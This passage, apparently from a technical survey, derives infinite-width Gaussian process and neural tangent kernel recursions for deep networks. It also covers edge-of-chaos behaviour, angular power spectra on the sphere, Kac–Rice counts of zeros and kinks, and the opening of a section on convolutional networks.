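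The argument requires the depth $L$ to stay fixed. Each layer adds its own error and passes on the errors it received, so the total error vanishes for any given $L$ but may not vanish if $L$ grows with $n$.

Lee and colleagues instead used the central limit theorem, taking the widths of the hidden layers to infinity one at a time, starting with the first. Their appendix gives a derivation for Gaussian weights that does not depend on the order of the limits. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) derives the deep fully connected case from a convergence theorem that covers several architectures.

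The limit solves the joint law at several inputs, so Bayesian prediction has an explicit formula. Let $\mathbf K$ be the kernel matrix of the training inputs, $\mathbf k$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, $\mathbf t$ the training targets, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise in the targets. The prediction at $x_*$ is then Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean}=\mathbf k^{T}(\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf t,\qquad \text{variance}=K(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf k^{T}(\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

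Lee and colleagues tried this on the image data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. As ordinary trained networks got wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process. The best Gaussian process often beat the trained networks.

The recursion for a pair of inputs involves only three numbers and doesn't depend on any other input, so each extra layer adds one small update per pair. When the integral has no closed form, the same table of its values works for every layer.

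### ReLU and the approach to full correlation

For the normalised ReLU with $C_W=1$ and no biases, the variances never change, so only the correlation $\rho$ moves. Each layer applies the map $\kappa$. Starting from orthogonal inputs, the correlations are

$$0,\quad 0.318,\quad 0.494,\quad 0.605,\quad 0.681,\ \dots$$

and after ten layers the correlation is 0.872. The limit is 1. To find the rate, write $\rho=\cos\theta$. The arc-cosine formula then reads

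$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1}=\cos\theta_\ell+\frac{\sin\theta_\ell-\theta_\ell\cos\theta_\ell}{\pi}.$$

For small angles the fraction is about $\theta_\ell^3/(3\pi)$, and $\cos\theta\approx1-\theta^2/2$, so

$$\theta_{\ell+1}\approx\theta_\ell-\frac{\theta_\ell^2}{3\pi},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac1{\theta_{\ell+1}}\approx\frac1{\theta_\ell}+\frac1{3\pi}.$$

The reciprocal of the angle grows by $1/(3\pi)$ per layer. After $L$ layers $\theta_L\approx3\pi/L$, and

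$$1-\rho_L\approx\frac{\theta_L^2}{2}\approx\frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}.$$

This rate does not depend on the starting angle. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved it in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* by expanding $\kappa$ in powers of $1-\rho$.

The formula is inaccurate at moderate depth. For orthogonal inputs, $1-\rho$ is 0.128 after 10 layers, but the formula gives 0.444. After 100 layers, $1-\rho$ is 0.0036 and the formula gives 0.0044. The formula becomes accurate slowly because the next term in the expansion replaces $L$ by $L+\tfrac32\ln L$ plus a constant.

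Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, change only the constant factor in $1-\rho$ at large depth. If the added branch uses ordinary ReLU with $C_W=2$, each layer moves the correlation half as far, so $1-\rho$ is eventually four times as large as without skip connections. With or without them, a very deep, infinitely wide network without biases computes nearly the same random multiple of $\|x\|$ for every input $x$, so the prior over functions is close to useless.

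### Fixed points and the edge of chaos

For most activations the variance moves too. At a single input the recursion is $q\mapsto C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E[\phi(\sqrt q\,Z)^2]$, with $Z$ a standard Gaussian. Suppose that it settles at a positive value $q^*$. Near that value, the correlation follows

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac{C_b+C_W\,D_\phi(q^*,q^*,q^*\rho)}{q^*}.$$

Identical inputs stay identical, so $\kappa(1)=1$ whatever the activation. By the derivative identity for $D_\phi$, the slope there is

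$$\chi=\kappa'(1)=C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}Z)^2\big].$$

The power series of $\kappa$ has non-negative coefficients, so $\kappa$ is convex between 0 and 1, and the slope at 1 decides what happens:

- If $\chi<1$, the curve lies above the diagonal and every such correlation climbs to 1. The gap $1-\rho$ eventually shrinks by a factor $\chi$ per layer, so it falls by a factor $e$ every $-1/\ln\chi$ layers (about 9.5 layers for $\chi=0.9$). This is the ordered phase.
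- If $\chi>1$, the curve dips below the diagonal near 1 and crosses it at some $\rho^*<1$, to which the correlations converge. Even very similar inputs end up with correlation $\rho^*$. This is the chaotic phase.
- The edge of chaos is the set of pairs $(C_W,C_b)$ with $\chi=1$. For nonlinear activations the correlation still tends to 1, but only as a power of the depth.

If one treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, the mean squared gradient changes by the same factor $\chi$ per layer going back from the output. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

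For a smooth activation the edge is a curve, with one point for each $q^*$. The two conditions $\chi=1$ and $q\mapsto q$ give $C_W=1/\mathbb E[\phi'^2]$ and $C_b=q^*-\mathbb E[\phi^2]/\mathbb E[\phi'^2]$, with both averages at variance $q^*$. For erf these are elementary:

$$C_W=\frac\pi4\sqrt{1+4q^*},\qquad C_b=q^*-\frac12\sqrt{1+4q^*}\,\arcsin\frac{2q^*}{1+2q^*}.$$

A signal variance of one, for example, requires $C_W\approx1.756$ and $C_b\approx0.184$. For ReLU, the edge is the single point $C_W=2$, $C_b=0$. Without biases, changing $C_W$ rescales the output of a ReLU network but doesn't change the correlations, so ReLU has no chaotic phase like tanh's.

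On the edge of chaos, a smooth activation has $\kappa(\rho)\approx\rho+(1-\rho)^2/\beta$ near $\rho=1$, with $\beta=2\,\mathbb E[\phi'^2]/(q^*\,\mathbb E[\phi''^2])$. Each layer then adds about $1/\beta$ to $1/(1-\rho)$, so $1-\rho\approx\beta/L$ after $L$ layers. For ReLU, $1-\rho$ shrinks faster, as $1/L^2$, because the kink adds a term in $(1-\rho)^{3/2}$ to $\kappa$. For erf, $\beta=(1+4q^*)/(2q^{*2})$, which is 2.5 at $q^*=1$ and 70 at $q^*=0.1$. Differences between inputs last through more layers when $q^*$ is small because the signal stays in the nearly linear part of the activation.

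Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the point on the edge where $\beta$ is about equal to the depth. For tanh networks of depth 200 on MNIST, this rule gave a bias standard deviation of 0.022, and a direct search found 0.020 to be best. After 100 epochs of training, networks of depth 200 and width 300 initialized on the edge reached test accuracies of 93.6% with ReLU, 97.2% with tanh and 97.6% with ELU. In the ordered phase all three stayed near 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. These results fit the slower collapse of smooth activations, although the activations also differ in other ways that affect training.

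*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* calculates how far the edge moves at finite width by following the squared distance between two nearby inputs, which each layer multiplies by a random factor. When these factors have mean one, their product shrinks with depth in most networks, while a few networks with large products keep the average from shrinking. To preserve the distance in a typical network, $\chi$ must therefore be slightly above one. For tanh with $C_b=0.05$, the calculated shift in $C_W$ is $7.9/n$ at width $n$. At width 64 that is 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. At the same width, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output with the infinite-width setting and 0.83 with the corrected setting.

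### The end of the edge, where the correlation survives

Networks on the edge behave differently at $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1/\phi'(0)^2$, where the variance of a tanh or sine network falls to zero in proportion to $1/\ell$. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) found in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that the correlation there can converge to a limit that still depends on the inputs.

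The sine activation makes this easy to check, because its recursion has a closed form. At this point it is $C_W=1$, and for two inputs of equal variance $q$,

$$q\mapsto\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-2q}\big),\qquad \rho\mapsto\frac{\sinh(q\rho)}{\sinh q}.$$

For small $q$, each layer lowers a positive correlation by about $\rho(1-\rho^2)q^2/6$. Since $q$ is about $1/\ell$ at layer $\ell$, these changes add up to a finite total. Starting from variance one, a correlation of 0.5 tends to about 0.41 and a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.86. However, the output variance falls to about $1/L$. If $\phi''(0)\neq0$, the changes are of order $1/\ell$, so their sum diverges and the limit no longer depends on the inputs in this way.

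### Activations with zero mean

Some activations drive distinct inputs towards independence. If the inputs have preactivation variance one, there are no biases, and $C_W=1/\mathbb E[\phi(Z)^2]$, then the variance stays at one and $\kappa(\rho)=\sum_ka_k^2\rho^k$, where the $a_k$ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation after scaling to mean square one. Hence $\kappa(0)=a_0^2$, the squared Gaussian mean of the scaled activation.

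If the activation has zero Gaussian mean, zero is a fixed point of $\kappa$ with slope $a_1^2$, which is below 1 unless the activation is linear. For a nonlinear activation, the series gives $|\kappa(\rho)|<|\rho|$ when $0<|\rho|<1$. The correlation between any two inputs that are not multiples of each other therefore tends to zero with depth, and each layer eventually multiplies it by about $a_1^2$. Because the outputs are jointly Gaussian, they become independent in the limit. If the mean is not zero, $\kappa(0)$ is positive and the correlation cannot converge to zero. Under this normalisation, deep and very wide networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation is nonlinear with zero Gaussian mean. At any finite width, a dependence of order $1/n$ remains.

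Tanh and erf have zero mean because they are odd. For tanh, $a_1^2\approx0.93$, so a weak correlation shrinks by about 7% per layer. ReLU and GELU have nonzero mean, but subtracting a suitable constant from either makes its mean zero. For ReLU the constant is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.426, 0.356 and 0.291 over three layers, whereas ordinary ReLU would raise it.

For the shifted ReLU with the matching value $C_W\approx2.93$, each layer maps the variance $q$ to $q+0.467(\sqrt q-1)^2$. A variance below one drifts up to one, but a variance even slightly above one grows without bound. For tanh, the variance returns to one from either side.

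### The neural tangent kernel

The kernel $K$ describes a network before training. For training by gradient descent one needs the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial p},$$

where the sum runs over all parameters $p$ of the network $f$. With very small steps and the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the output at $x$ changes at the rate $-\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)(f(x_i)-y_i)$. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, as the width grows, $\Theta$ tends to a fixed kernel that training does not change. Training then amounts to solving a linear equation.

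The result requires parameters with unit variance, so we write each weight as $\sqrt{C_W/n}$ times a standard Gaussian $\omega$ and each bias as $\sqrt{C_b}$ times another standard Gaussian. We get the recursion by separating the parameters that feed directly into layer $\ell+1$ from all earlier ones.

1. The direct weights and bias of a unit in layer $\ell+1$ contribute $C_b+\frac{C_W}n\sum_j\phi(z_j)\phi(z_j')$, where $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are the preactivations of unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the two inputs. This is the layer covariance, which tends to $K^{(\ell+1)}$.
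2. By the chain rule, the earlier parameters contribute $\frac{C_W}n\sum_{j,k}\omega_j\omega_k\,\phi'(z_j)\phi'(z_k')\,\Theta^{(\ell)}_{jk}$. The terms with $j\neq k$ vanish in the limit, and the rest average to $C_W\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$ times $\Theta^{(\ell)}$.

Writing $\dot K^{(\ell+1)}=C_W\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$, the result is

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}=K^{(\ell+1)}+\dot K^{(\ell+1)}\,\Theta^{(\ell)},\qquad \Theta^{(1)}=K^{(1)}.$$

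By the derivative identity for $D_\phi$, any closed form for the covariance also gives the tangent kernel. Unrolling the recursion turns it into a sum over layers:

$$\Theta^{(L+1)}=\sum_{h=1}^{L+1}K^{(h)}\prod_{m=h+1}^{L+1}\dot K^{(m)}.$$

*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives the recursion in the form above. *Infinite Width Graph Neural Networks for Node Regression/ Classification* (2023) mistakenly adds $C_b$ to $\dot K$. The bias is a constant, so it drops out of the derivative.

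With the normalised ReLU, the two kernels behave differently at depth. For an input with variance one, every term of the sum is 1, so $\Theta(x,x)=L+1$. For two inputs in different directions, $\dot K^{(m)}=1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them one layer below. This angle is about $3\pi/m$, so the factor is about $1-3/m$, the product is about $(h/L)^3$, and the sum is about $L/4$. The ratio $\Theta(x,x')/\Theta(x,x)$ therefore tends to one quarter for every such pair. For orthogonal inputs, the ratio is 0.316 after ten hidden layers and falls slowly with further depth. The covariance kernel tends to a matrix of ones, which has no inverse. The tangent kernel's diagonal entries stay larger than the others, so it can still fit the training data, but in the limit it gives every pair of inputs in different directions the same similarity.

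Combette and colleagues prove that, at the end of the edge of chaos, the tangent kernel becomes proportional to the output correlation as depth grows. This correlation still depends on the inputs, so the tangent kernel does too.

### What kind of solution this is

The infinite-width kernel is computed by applying a one-layer map repeatedly. For ReLU or erf, this map is elementary, so the kernel at any given depth is too. But the formula for depth $L$ nests the map $L$ times, and for most activations nobody has found a simpler expression with $L$ as a variable. Large-depth rates such as $9\pi^2/(2L^2)$ come from analysing the map near its fixed point.

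Before Lee and colleagues, Hazan and Jaakkola found a closed form for a different network with two infinite hidden layers. They index the first-layer units by their weight vectors $w$ and draw the weights into the second layer from a Gaussian process over $w$, so units with similar $w$ have similar outgoing weights. When the covariance of these outgoing weights is proportional to $\exp(-\alpha\|w_1-w_2\|^2/2)$, the average over pairs of first-layer units is again a Gaussian integral. For ReLU and the step function, they could then apply the arc-cosine formula twice, replacing $\rho$ with $\alpha\rho/(1+\alpha)$ the first time.

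As $\alpha$ grows, the weights become independent and the result approaches the standard recursion, up to a constant factor. At $\alpha=1$, orthogonal inputs reach a correlation of 0.62 after two ReLU layers, compared with 0.49 for independent weights. The construction covers only two hidden layers.

*Deep and Wide Neural Networks Covariance Estimation* (Arratia, Cabaña and León, 2020) expresses the recursion in Hermite polynomials, with explicit forms for the step function, ReLU and the sigmoid. Each step can then be computed even when the integral has no elementary value, but the formula for the covariance is still recursive.

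The coefficients $a_k^2$ of the correlation map $\kappa$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as the probabilities that an individual has $k$ children. *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (Liang and Tran-Bach, 2020) uses this to connect deep kernels with branching processes. Applying $\kappa$ $L$ times gives the generating function for the size of generation $L$, which rarely has a simple form. Its value at $\rho=0$ is the probability that the family has died out by then. For ReLU, the mean number of children is one, and the extinction probabilities are the correlations 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 found above. A zero-mean activation has $a_0=0$, so every individual has at least one child and the family never dies out.

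Branching processes with an explicit law for every generation are rare. One of them has probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ of $k$ children. Its map is $\kappa(\rho)=1/(2-\rho)$, and applying it $L$ times gives

$$\kappa^{(L)}(\rho)=\frac{L-(L-1)\rho}{L+1-L\rho},\qquad 1-\kappa^{(L)}(\rho)=\frac{1-\rho}{1+L(1-\rho)}.$$

Some activation has this correlation map, by the converse result of Daniely, Frostig and Singer. For inputs with preactivation variance one, this activation's deep kernel is an elementary function of both $\rho$ and $L$. The other easy cases are the linear network and the pure Hermite activation $h_k$, for which $\kappa^{(L)}(\rho)=\rho^{k^L}$.

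The composition $\kappa^{(L)}$ also has non-negative coefficients that sum to one, so by the same converse it is the correlation map of a single layer with some other activation. When all inputs have the same suitable length, an infinitely wide network of any depth therefore has the same output distribution as an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Liang and Tran-Bach use this in an algorithm that replaces a stack of layers with one layer of random features and a new activation function.

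## Covariance across inputs: spectra, roughness and zero counts

The infinite-width recursion gives the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs. Because the outputs are jointly Gaussian, this covariance also determines the statistics of the random function over all inputs, including how fast it oscillates, how steep it is and how often it crosses zero.

To study this, restrict the inputs to the unit sphere $S^d$, the set of vectors of length one with $d+1$ components. Then $S^1$ is a circle and $S^2$ is the surface of an ordinary ball. Leave out the biases and scale the weights so that every layer has variance one. The output $f$ is then a Gaussian process with autocovariance

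$$\mathbb E[f(x)f(x')]=\kappa^{(L)}(x\cdot x'),$$

where $\kappa^{(L)}$ is the correlation map composed $L$ times. This depends only on the angle between the inputs, so rotating the sphere leaves the distribution of $f$ unchanged. Probabilists call such a process an isotropic random field.

### The angular power spectrum

On a circle, one can split a function into sines and cosines. On a sphere, the spherical harmonics do the same job. They come in degrees $k=0,1,2,\dots$, and those of higher degree oscillate faster. Degree 0 contains the constants and degree 1 the linear functions, and on $S^2$ there are $2k+1$ independent harmonics of degree $k$. The expansion of $f$ is

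$$f(x)=\sum_{k\ge0}\sum_j a_{kj}\,Y_{kj}(x),$$

where the $a_{kj}$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero. By symmetry, their variance $C_k$ depends only on the degree. The sequence $C_0,C_1,\dots$ is the angular power spectrum.

In the same basis the covariance is $\kappa^{(L)}(t)=\sum_kp_k\,G_k(t)$, where $G_k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ with $G_k(1)=1$ (a Legendre polynomial on $S^2$) and $p_k$ is the share of the variance at degree $k$. The shares are non-negative and sum to $\kappa^{(L)}(1)=1$, so Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues treat them as a probability distribution over degrees in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

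For one hidden layer of ReLU units on $S^2$, integrating the arc-cosine formula against the Legendre polynomials gives the variance fractions $p_0=3/8$, $p_1=1/2$ and $p_2=15/128$. All higher degrees together account for the remaining $1/128$, which is less than one per cent.

### The slope at zero angle and the three regimes

By the chain rule, the derivative of $\kappa^{(L)}$ at $t$ is a product of $L$ factors, each of them $\kappa'$ at the correlation reached one layer earlier. At $t=1$ that correlation is 1 in every layer, so all the factors are equal and

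$$\frac{d}{dt}\kappa^{(L)}(t)\Big|_{t=1}=\kappa'(1)^L,\qquad \kappa'(1)=\frac{\mathbb E[\phi'(Z)^2]}{\mathbb E[\phi(Z)^2]},$$

with $Z$ a standard Gaussian. This is one of the few properties of the deep kernel with a simple formula in $L$ for every activation. It also has a direct meaning. Since $G_k'(1)=k(k+d-1)/d$, differentiating the expansion gives

$$\sum_kp_k\,k(k+d-1)=d\,\kappa'(1)^L,$$

and the left side is the mean squared gradient of $f$ on the sphere. The number $\kappa'(1)$ is the $\chi$ that separates the ordered phase from the chaotic one. Di Lillo and colleagues derive three regimes from it:

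- If $\kappa'(1)<1$ (low disorder), the mean squared gradient falls exponentially with depth, and $f$ tends to a random constant.
- If $\kappa'(1)=1$ (the sparse regime), $f$ also tends to a random constant in mean square, but its mean squared gradient stays equal to $d$ at every depth.
- If $\kappa'(1)>1$ (high disorder), $f$ does not become constant, and its mean squared gradient grows exponentially.

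The Gaussian activation $e^{-t^2/2}$ has $\kappa'(1)=1/3$, and tanh has $\kappa'(1)\approx1.18$. ReLU has $\mathbb E[\phi'^2]=\mathbb E[\phi^2]=\tfrac12$, so $\kappa'(1)=1$ and it falls in the sparse regime. Di Lillo and colleagues list GELU as low disorder, but the GELU covariance formula gives $\kappa'(1)=0.456/0.425\approx1.07$, which is high disorder. With this scaling, the correlation of a GELU network tends to about 0.76 rather than 1 as depth grows.

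With biases of variance $C_b$, the first layer applies the extra map $\rho\mapsto C_b+(1-C_b)\rho$. The slope becomes $(1-C_b)\chi^L$, so $\chi$ still determines the regime. Di Lillo and colleagues apply the extra map at every layer, which would wrongly move the boundary between regimes to $\chi=1/(1-C_b)$.

In the sparse regime, a function that is almost constant keeps the same average steepness, so it must be steep on a small part of the sphere. Di Lillo and colleagues describe deep ReLU networks as nearly flat functions with isolated spikes. They estimated spectra on $S^2$ from 200 random networks of width 500. For ReLU, covering 99% of the variance took degrees 0 to 4 at depth 20 but only degrees 0 and 1 at depth 80. Covering 99.99% took degrees up to 14 at depth 1 and up to 59 at depth 80. For tanh, covering half the variance took degrees up to 15 at depth 40, 77 at depth 60 and 399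 at depth 80. The typical degree should grow as $\kappa'(1)^{L/2}$, or 5.1-fold every 20 layers, which matches the simulations.

### The tail of the ReLU spectrum

How fast the spectrum decays at high degree determines which functions regression with the kernel can produce. As Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved, depth does not change this rate for ReLU. Their theorem reads the rate off the behaviour of the kernel near $t=\pm1$, in the same way that a kink in a function on the line sets the decay of its Fourier coefficients. If the first non-integer power in the expansion around those points is $s^\nu$, where $s$ is the distance from the endpoint, then $p_k$ falls as $k^{-2\nu-1}$. For ReLU,

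$$\kappa(1-s)=1-s+c\,s^{3/2}+\cdots,\qquad c=\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}.$$

Substituting this expansion into itself gives $1-s+2c\,s^{3/2}+\cdots$, and $L$ layers give $1-s+Lc\,s^{3/2}+\cdots$. The exponent stays at $3/2$, so $p_k$ falls as $k^{-4}$ at every depth, and only the constant in front grows, in proportion to $L$ when $L$ is large. Deeper networks have power at every degree, including the odd degrees above 1, where a single layer has none. The tangent kernel behaves similarly, with exponent $1/2$ at every depth.

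Bietti and Bach also tested regression with these kernels on 50,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy was 98.60% with one hidden layer and between 98.65% and 98.67% with two, three or four.

This seems to conflict with the regimes above, in which depth moves nearly all of the ReLU variance to degree 0. But Bietti and Bach's result concerns only the limit of high degree, and depth changes where that limit begins. In the previous section, each ReLU layer added about $1/(3\pi)$ to the reciprocal of a small angle. An angle $\theta$ therefore becomes $\theta/(1+L\theta/3\pi)$ after $L$ layers, and

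$$\kappa^{(L)}(\cos\theta)\approx1-\frac{\theta^2}{2\,(1+L\theta/3\pi)^2}.$$

For angles much smaller than $1/L$, this is $1-\theta^2/2+L\theta^3/(3\pi)$, which is Bietti and Bach's expansion with $s=\theta^2/2$. For small angles much larger than $1/L$, it is a constant plus $27\pi^3/(L^3\theta)$. On $S^2$ a term in $1/\theta$ contributes equally to every degree, because $\sum_kP_k(\cos\theta)=1/(2\sin(\theta/2))$ for the Legendre polynomials $P_k$. So $p_k$ is of order $1/L^3$ for degrees between 1 and about $L$, and of order $L/k^4$ beyond. The degrees above 0 add up to order $1/L^2$, which vanishes with depth, although the tail still decays as $k^{-4}$ and its constant grows with $L$.

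For the step activation, depth does change the rate. Its map is $1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}s^{1/2}+\cdots$, and each composition halves the exponent, which is $2^{-L}$ after $L$ hidden layers. The spectrum therefore decays more slowly with every layer, and the functions become rougher.

### Counting zeros with the Kac–Rice formula

Let $Z(t)$ be a smooth random function on an interval $I$. In a short piece of length $dt$, it crosses zero if its value is within about $|Z'(t)|\,dt$ of zero, on the side from which it is heading towards zero. Adding up the probabilities of these events gives the Kac–Rice formula for the expected number of zeros:

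$$\mathbb E[N(I)]=\int_Ip_{Z(t)}(0)\;\mathbb E\big[|Z'(t)|\;\big|\;Z(t)=0\big]\,dt,$$

where $p_{Z(t)}(0)$ is the probability density of $Z(t)$ at zero. If $Z$ is Gaussian with mean zero, the integrand depends only on the variance $S$ of $Z(t)$, the variance $Q$ of $Z'(t)$ and their covariance $C$:

$$\mathbb E[N(I)]=\frac1\pi\int_I\sqrt{\frac QS-\frac{C^2}{S^2}}\;dt.$$

Along a great circle of the sphere, the output of an infinitely wide network has $S=1$, $C=0$ and $Q=\kappa'(1)^L$. The expected number of zeros is therefore $2\kappa'(1)^{L/2}$. For ReLU this is 2 at every depth, the same as for a linear function, while for tanh it is about 1,400 after 80 layers.

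Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding formula for level sets. The expected $(d-1)$-dimensional volume of the set where $f=u$ is

$$e^{-u^2/2}\,\kappa'(1)^{L/2}\,V_{d-1}.$$

Here $V_{d-1}$ is the volume of an equator, which on $S^2$ is a circle of length $2\pi$. The proof needs $f$ to have continuous derivatives. Earlier theory guaranteed this only when $\kappa$ has two continuous derivatives at 1, which excludes ReLU. A newer result requires only that the exponent $\nu$ be above 1, which includes ReLU, where $\nu = 3/2$.

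For ReLU on $S^2$, the zero set has expected length $2\pi$ at any depth, but the length varies widely between draws. In the simulations of the 2024 paper, the average gap between the largest and smallest value of a ReLU output fell from 3.0 at depth 1 to 0.64 at depth 80. Most of the deep functions therefore have one sign everywhere, and those that cross zero must have zero sets much longer than $2\pi$ on average.

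When $\nu<1$, the level sets are fractal. After $L$ layers the exponent is $\nu^L$, and the level set has Hausdorff dimension $d-\nu^L$ with positive probability. For the step activation on $S^2$, the dimension is 1.5 with one hidden layer, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three, and the expected length is infinite. This holds only in the infinite-width limit. At finite width $n$, each first-layer step unit changes value across one great circle, and later layers depend only on which of these units are on. Any boundary between higher and lower outputs therefore lies on those $n$ circles, so its length is at most $2\pi n$.

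### Critical points and fluctuations

Critical points are the maxima, minima and saddles of a function, where its gradient vanishes. The same method gives their expected number, which depends on the second derivative of the kernel as well as the first. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, found that, as $L$ grows, this number tends to a positive constant if $\kappa'(1)<1$, grows as $L^{d/2}$ if $\kappa'(1)=1$ and grows as $\kappa'(1)^{Ld/2}$ if $\kappa'(1)>1$. The growth follows the ratio of the second derivative of $\kappa^{(L)}$ at 1 to the first, raised to the power $d/2$. When $\kappa'(1)=1$, each layer adds $\kappa''(1)$ to the second derivative and leaves the first unchanged, so the ratio grows in proportion to $L$. In the low-disorder regime the function flattens, but reducing its amplitude does not remove its critical points, so the count does not go to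 zero.

The theorem requires $\nu>2$ or a smooth kernel, so it doesn't cover ReLU, whose $\kappa''$ is infinite at 1. In Di Lillo's simulations, the number of critical points of ReLU functions kept rising as the grid became finer. This suggests that there are infinitely many in the limit, but nobody has proved it.

All of these are averages over the weights. In *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026) study how much such quantities vary from one network to another. They subtract from $f$ its average over the sphere, rescale the result to variance one, and integrate a function of it over the sphere. One such integral is the area where the rescaled output exceeds a level $u$. In the low-disorder regime, the integral converges in distribution to the same integral for a limiting random field, and this limit is usually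 not Gaussian.

In the other two regimes, the covariance of the rescaled output, after a further rescaling, tends to a function that behaves as $\theta^{-\alpha}$ at small angles $\theta$. Let $r$ be the lowest degree at which the integral has a non-zero Hermite component. For the area above any non-zero level, $r=2$, because removing the average removes degree 1. After standardisation, the integral tends to a Gaussian if $\alpha\ge d/r$ and to a non-Gaussian law if $\alpha<d/r$. When $\alpha$ is large, nearby points contribute most of the variance, so the integral behaves like a sum over many nearly independent patches. When $\alpha$ is small, distant points also contribute, and a few low-degree components remain influential.

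In the high-disorder regime, correlations converge to a fixed point $b<1$ of $\kappa$, and $\alpha=-2\ln\kappa'(b)/\ln\kappa'(1)$. For tanh, $b=0$ and $\kappa'(0)\approx0.93$, so $\alpha\approx0.88$. For ReLU, the $1/\theta$ term found above gives $\alpha=1$. On $S^2$ with $r=2$, the threshold for $\alpha$ is 1. The area above a non-zero level therefore has a non-Gaussian limit for tanh and a Gaussian limit for ReLU, which is exactly at the threshold. The threshold rises with dimension, so Gaussian limits become rarer.

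### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network with a single real input is piecewise linear, and its slope changes at points called kinks. A kink arises where the preactivation of some unit crosses zero, so counting kinks is a matter of counting zeros. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, did this for weights with $C_W=2$ and biases of variance $C_b$. In layer $\ell$ at infinite width, the expected density of zeros of a unit at input $t$ is

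$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ell\,C_b}}{\pi\,(2t^2+\ell\,C_b)}.$$

This density integrates to 1 over the real line, so each unit contributes one kink on average, whatever its layer. The density spreads out with depth, so fewer of the kinks from deeper layers fall in any fixed interval around zero.

Their derivation starts from the limiting Gaussian process, which does not by itself control the zeros of a finite network. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) starts from the finite network instead. Given the earlier layers, a preactivation is exactly Gaussian and is linear on each piece of the input line between kinks from those layers. The Gaussian Kac–Rice formula therefore holds exactly, with $S$, $Q$ and $C$ as averages over the units of the previous layer. These three numbers are fixed in layer 1 but random from layer 2 on, so computing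 the expected count runs into the same obstacle as computing the finite-width kernel.

If the widths grow in proportion to one another at fixed depth, the three numbers settle at $A_\ell+B_\ell t^2$, $B_\ell$ and $B_\ell t$. The constants start at $A_1=C_b$ and $B_1=C_W$ and follow $A_\ell=C_b+\tfrac12C_WA_{\ell-1}$ and $B_\ell=\tfrac12C_WB_{\ell-1}$. Each unit of layer $\ell$ then contributes on average

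$$\int_I\frac{\sqrt{A_\ell B_\ell}}{\pi\,(A_\ell+B_\ell t^2)}\,dt$$

kinks in $I$, up to an error that vanishes with width. A later layer can hide a kink only if all its units are inactive at that input, which has probability $2^{-n}$ at width $n$.

For $C_b=C_W=1$ and $I=[-1,1]$, the integral is $\frac2\pi\arctan\sqrt{B_\ell/A_\ell}$. The ratio $B_\ell/A_\ell$ is 1, $1/3$ and $1/7$ in the first three layers, which gives $1/2$, $1/3$ and about 0.230 kinks per unit. With one hidden layer of width $n$, the expected number of kinks is exactly $n/2$ at every width. With more layers the formula is only the leading term. Özkan and Hirsch compared it with simulated networks, counting linear pieces, of which there is one more than there are kinks:

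| Hidden widths | Predicted pieces | Simulated pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.00 | 8.94 ± 0.05 |
| 16, 16 | 14.33 | 14.16 ± 0.11 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 ± 0.21 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 ± 0.37 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 ± 0.36 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 ± 0.42 |

The last two rows have the same number of units, but a wider first layer gives more pieces because its units contribute more kinks in this interval.

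With several inputs, the kinks form surfaces, and Özkan and Hirsch give a similar formula for their expected total area. This area does not determine the number of linear regions, whereas the number of kinks on a line does. They also counted zero crossings of hidden units along line segments between patients in a breast cancer data set with 30 features. For networks with two hidden layers of width 64, the formula predicted 71.0 crossings between patients of different classes, and untrained networks had 70.6 on average. Training raised the number between classes by 19% and lowered the number between patients of the same class by 22–24%, so the formula describes only the untrained network.

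## Networks that reuse weights: convolution, recurrence and autocovariance in time

The infinite-width recursion relies on independent weights in every layer, which make each layer Gaussian given the one before. This argument still works for convolutional networks, which reuse weights at different positions within one layer, but not for recurrent networks, which reuse them at successive steps. Most of the resulting formulas still hold for recurrent networks.

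### Convolutional networks

A layer of a convolutional network has $n$ channels, and each channel holds one value per position of the image or signal. All positions in a channel apply the same weights to their own neighbourhoods. For a one-dimensional signal and a filter that covers $2k+1$ positions,

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)}(p)=b_i^{(\ell+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij,\beta}\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(p+\beta)\big),$$

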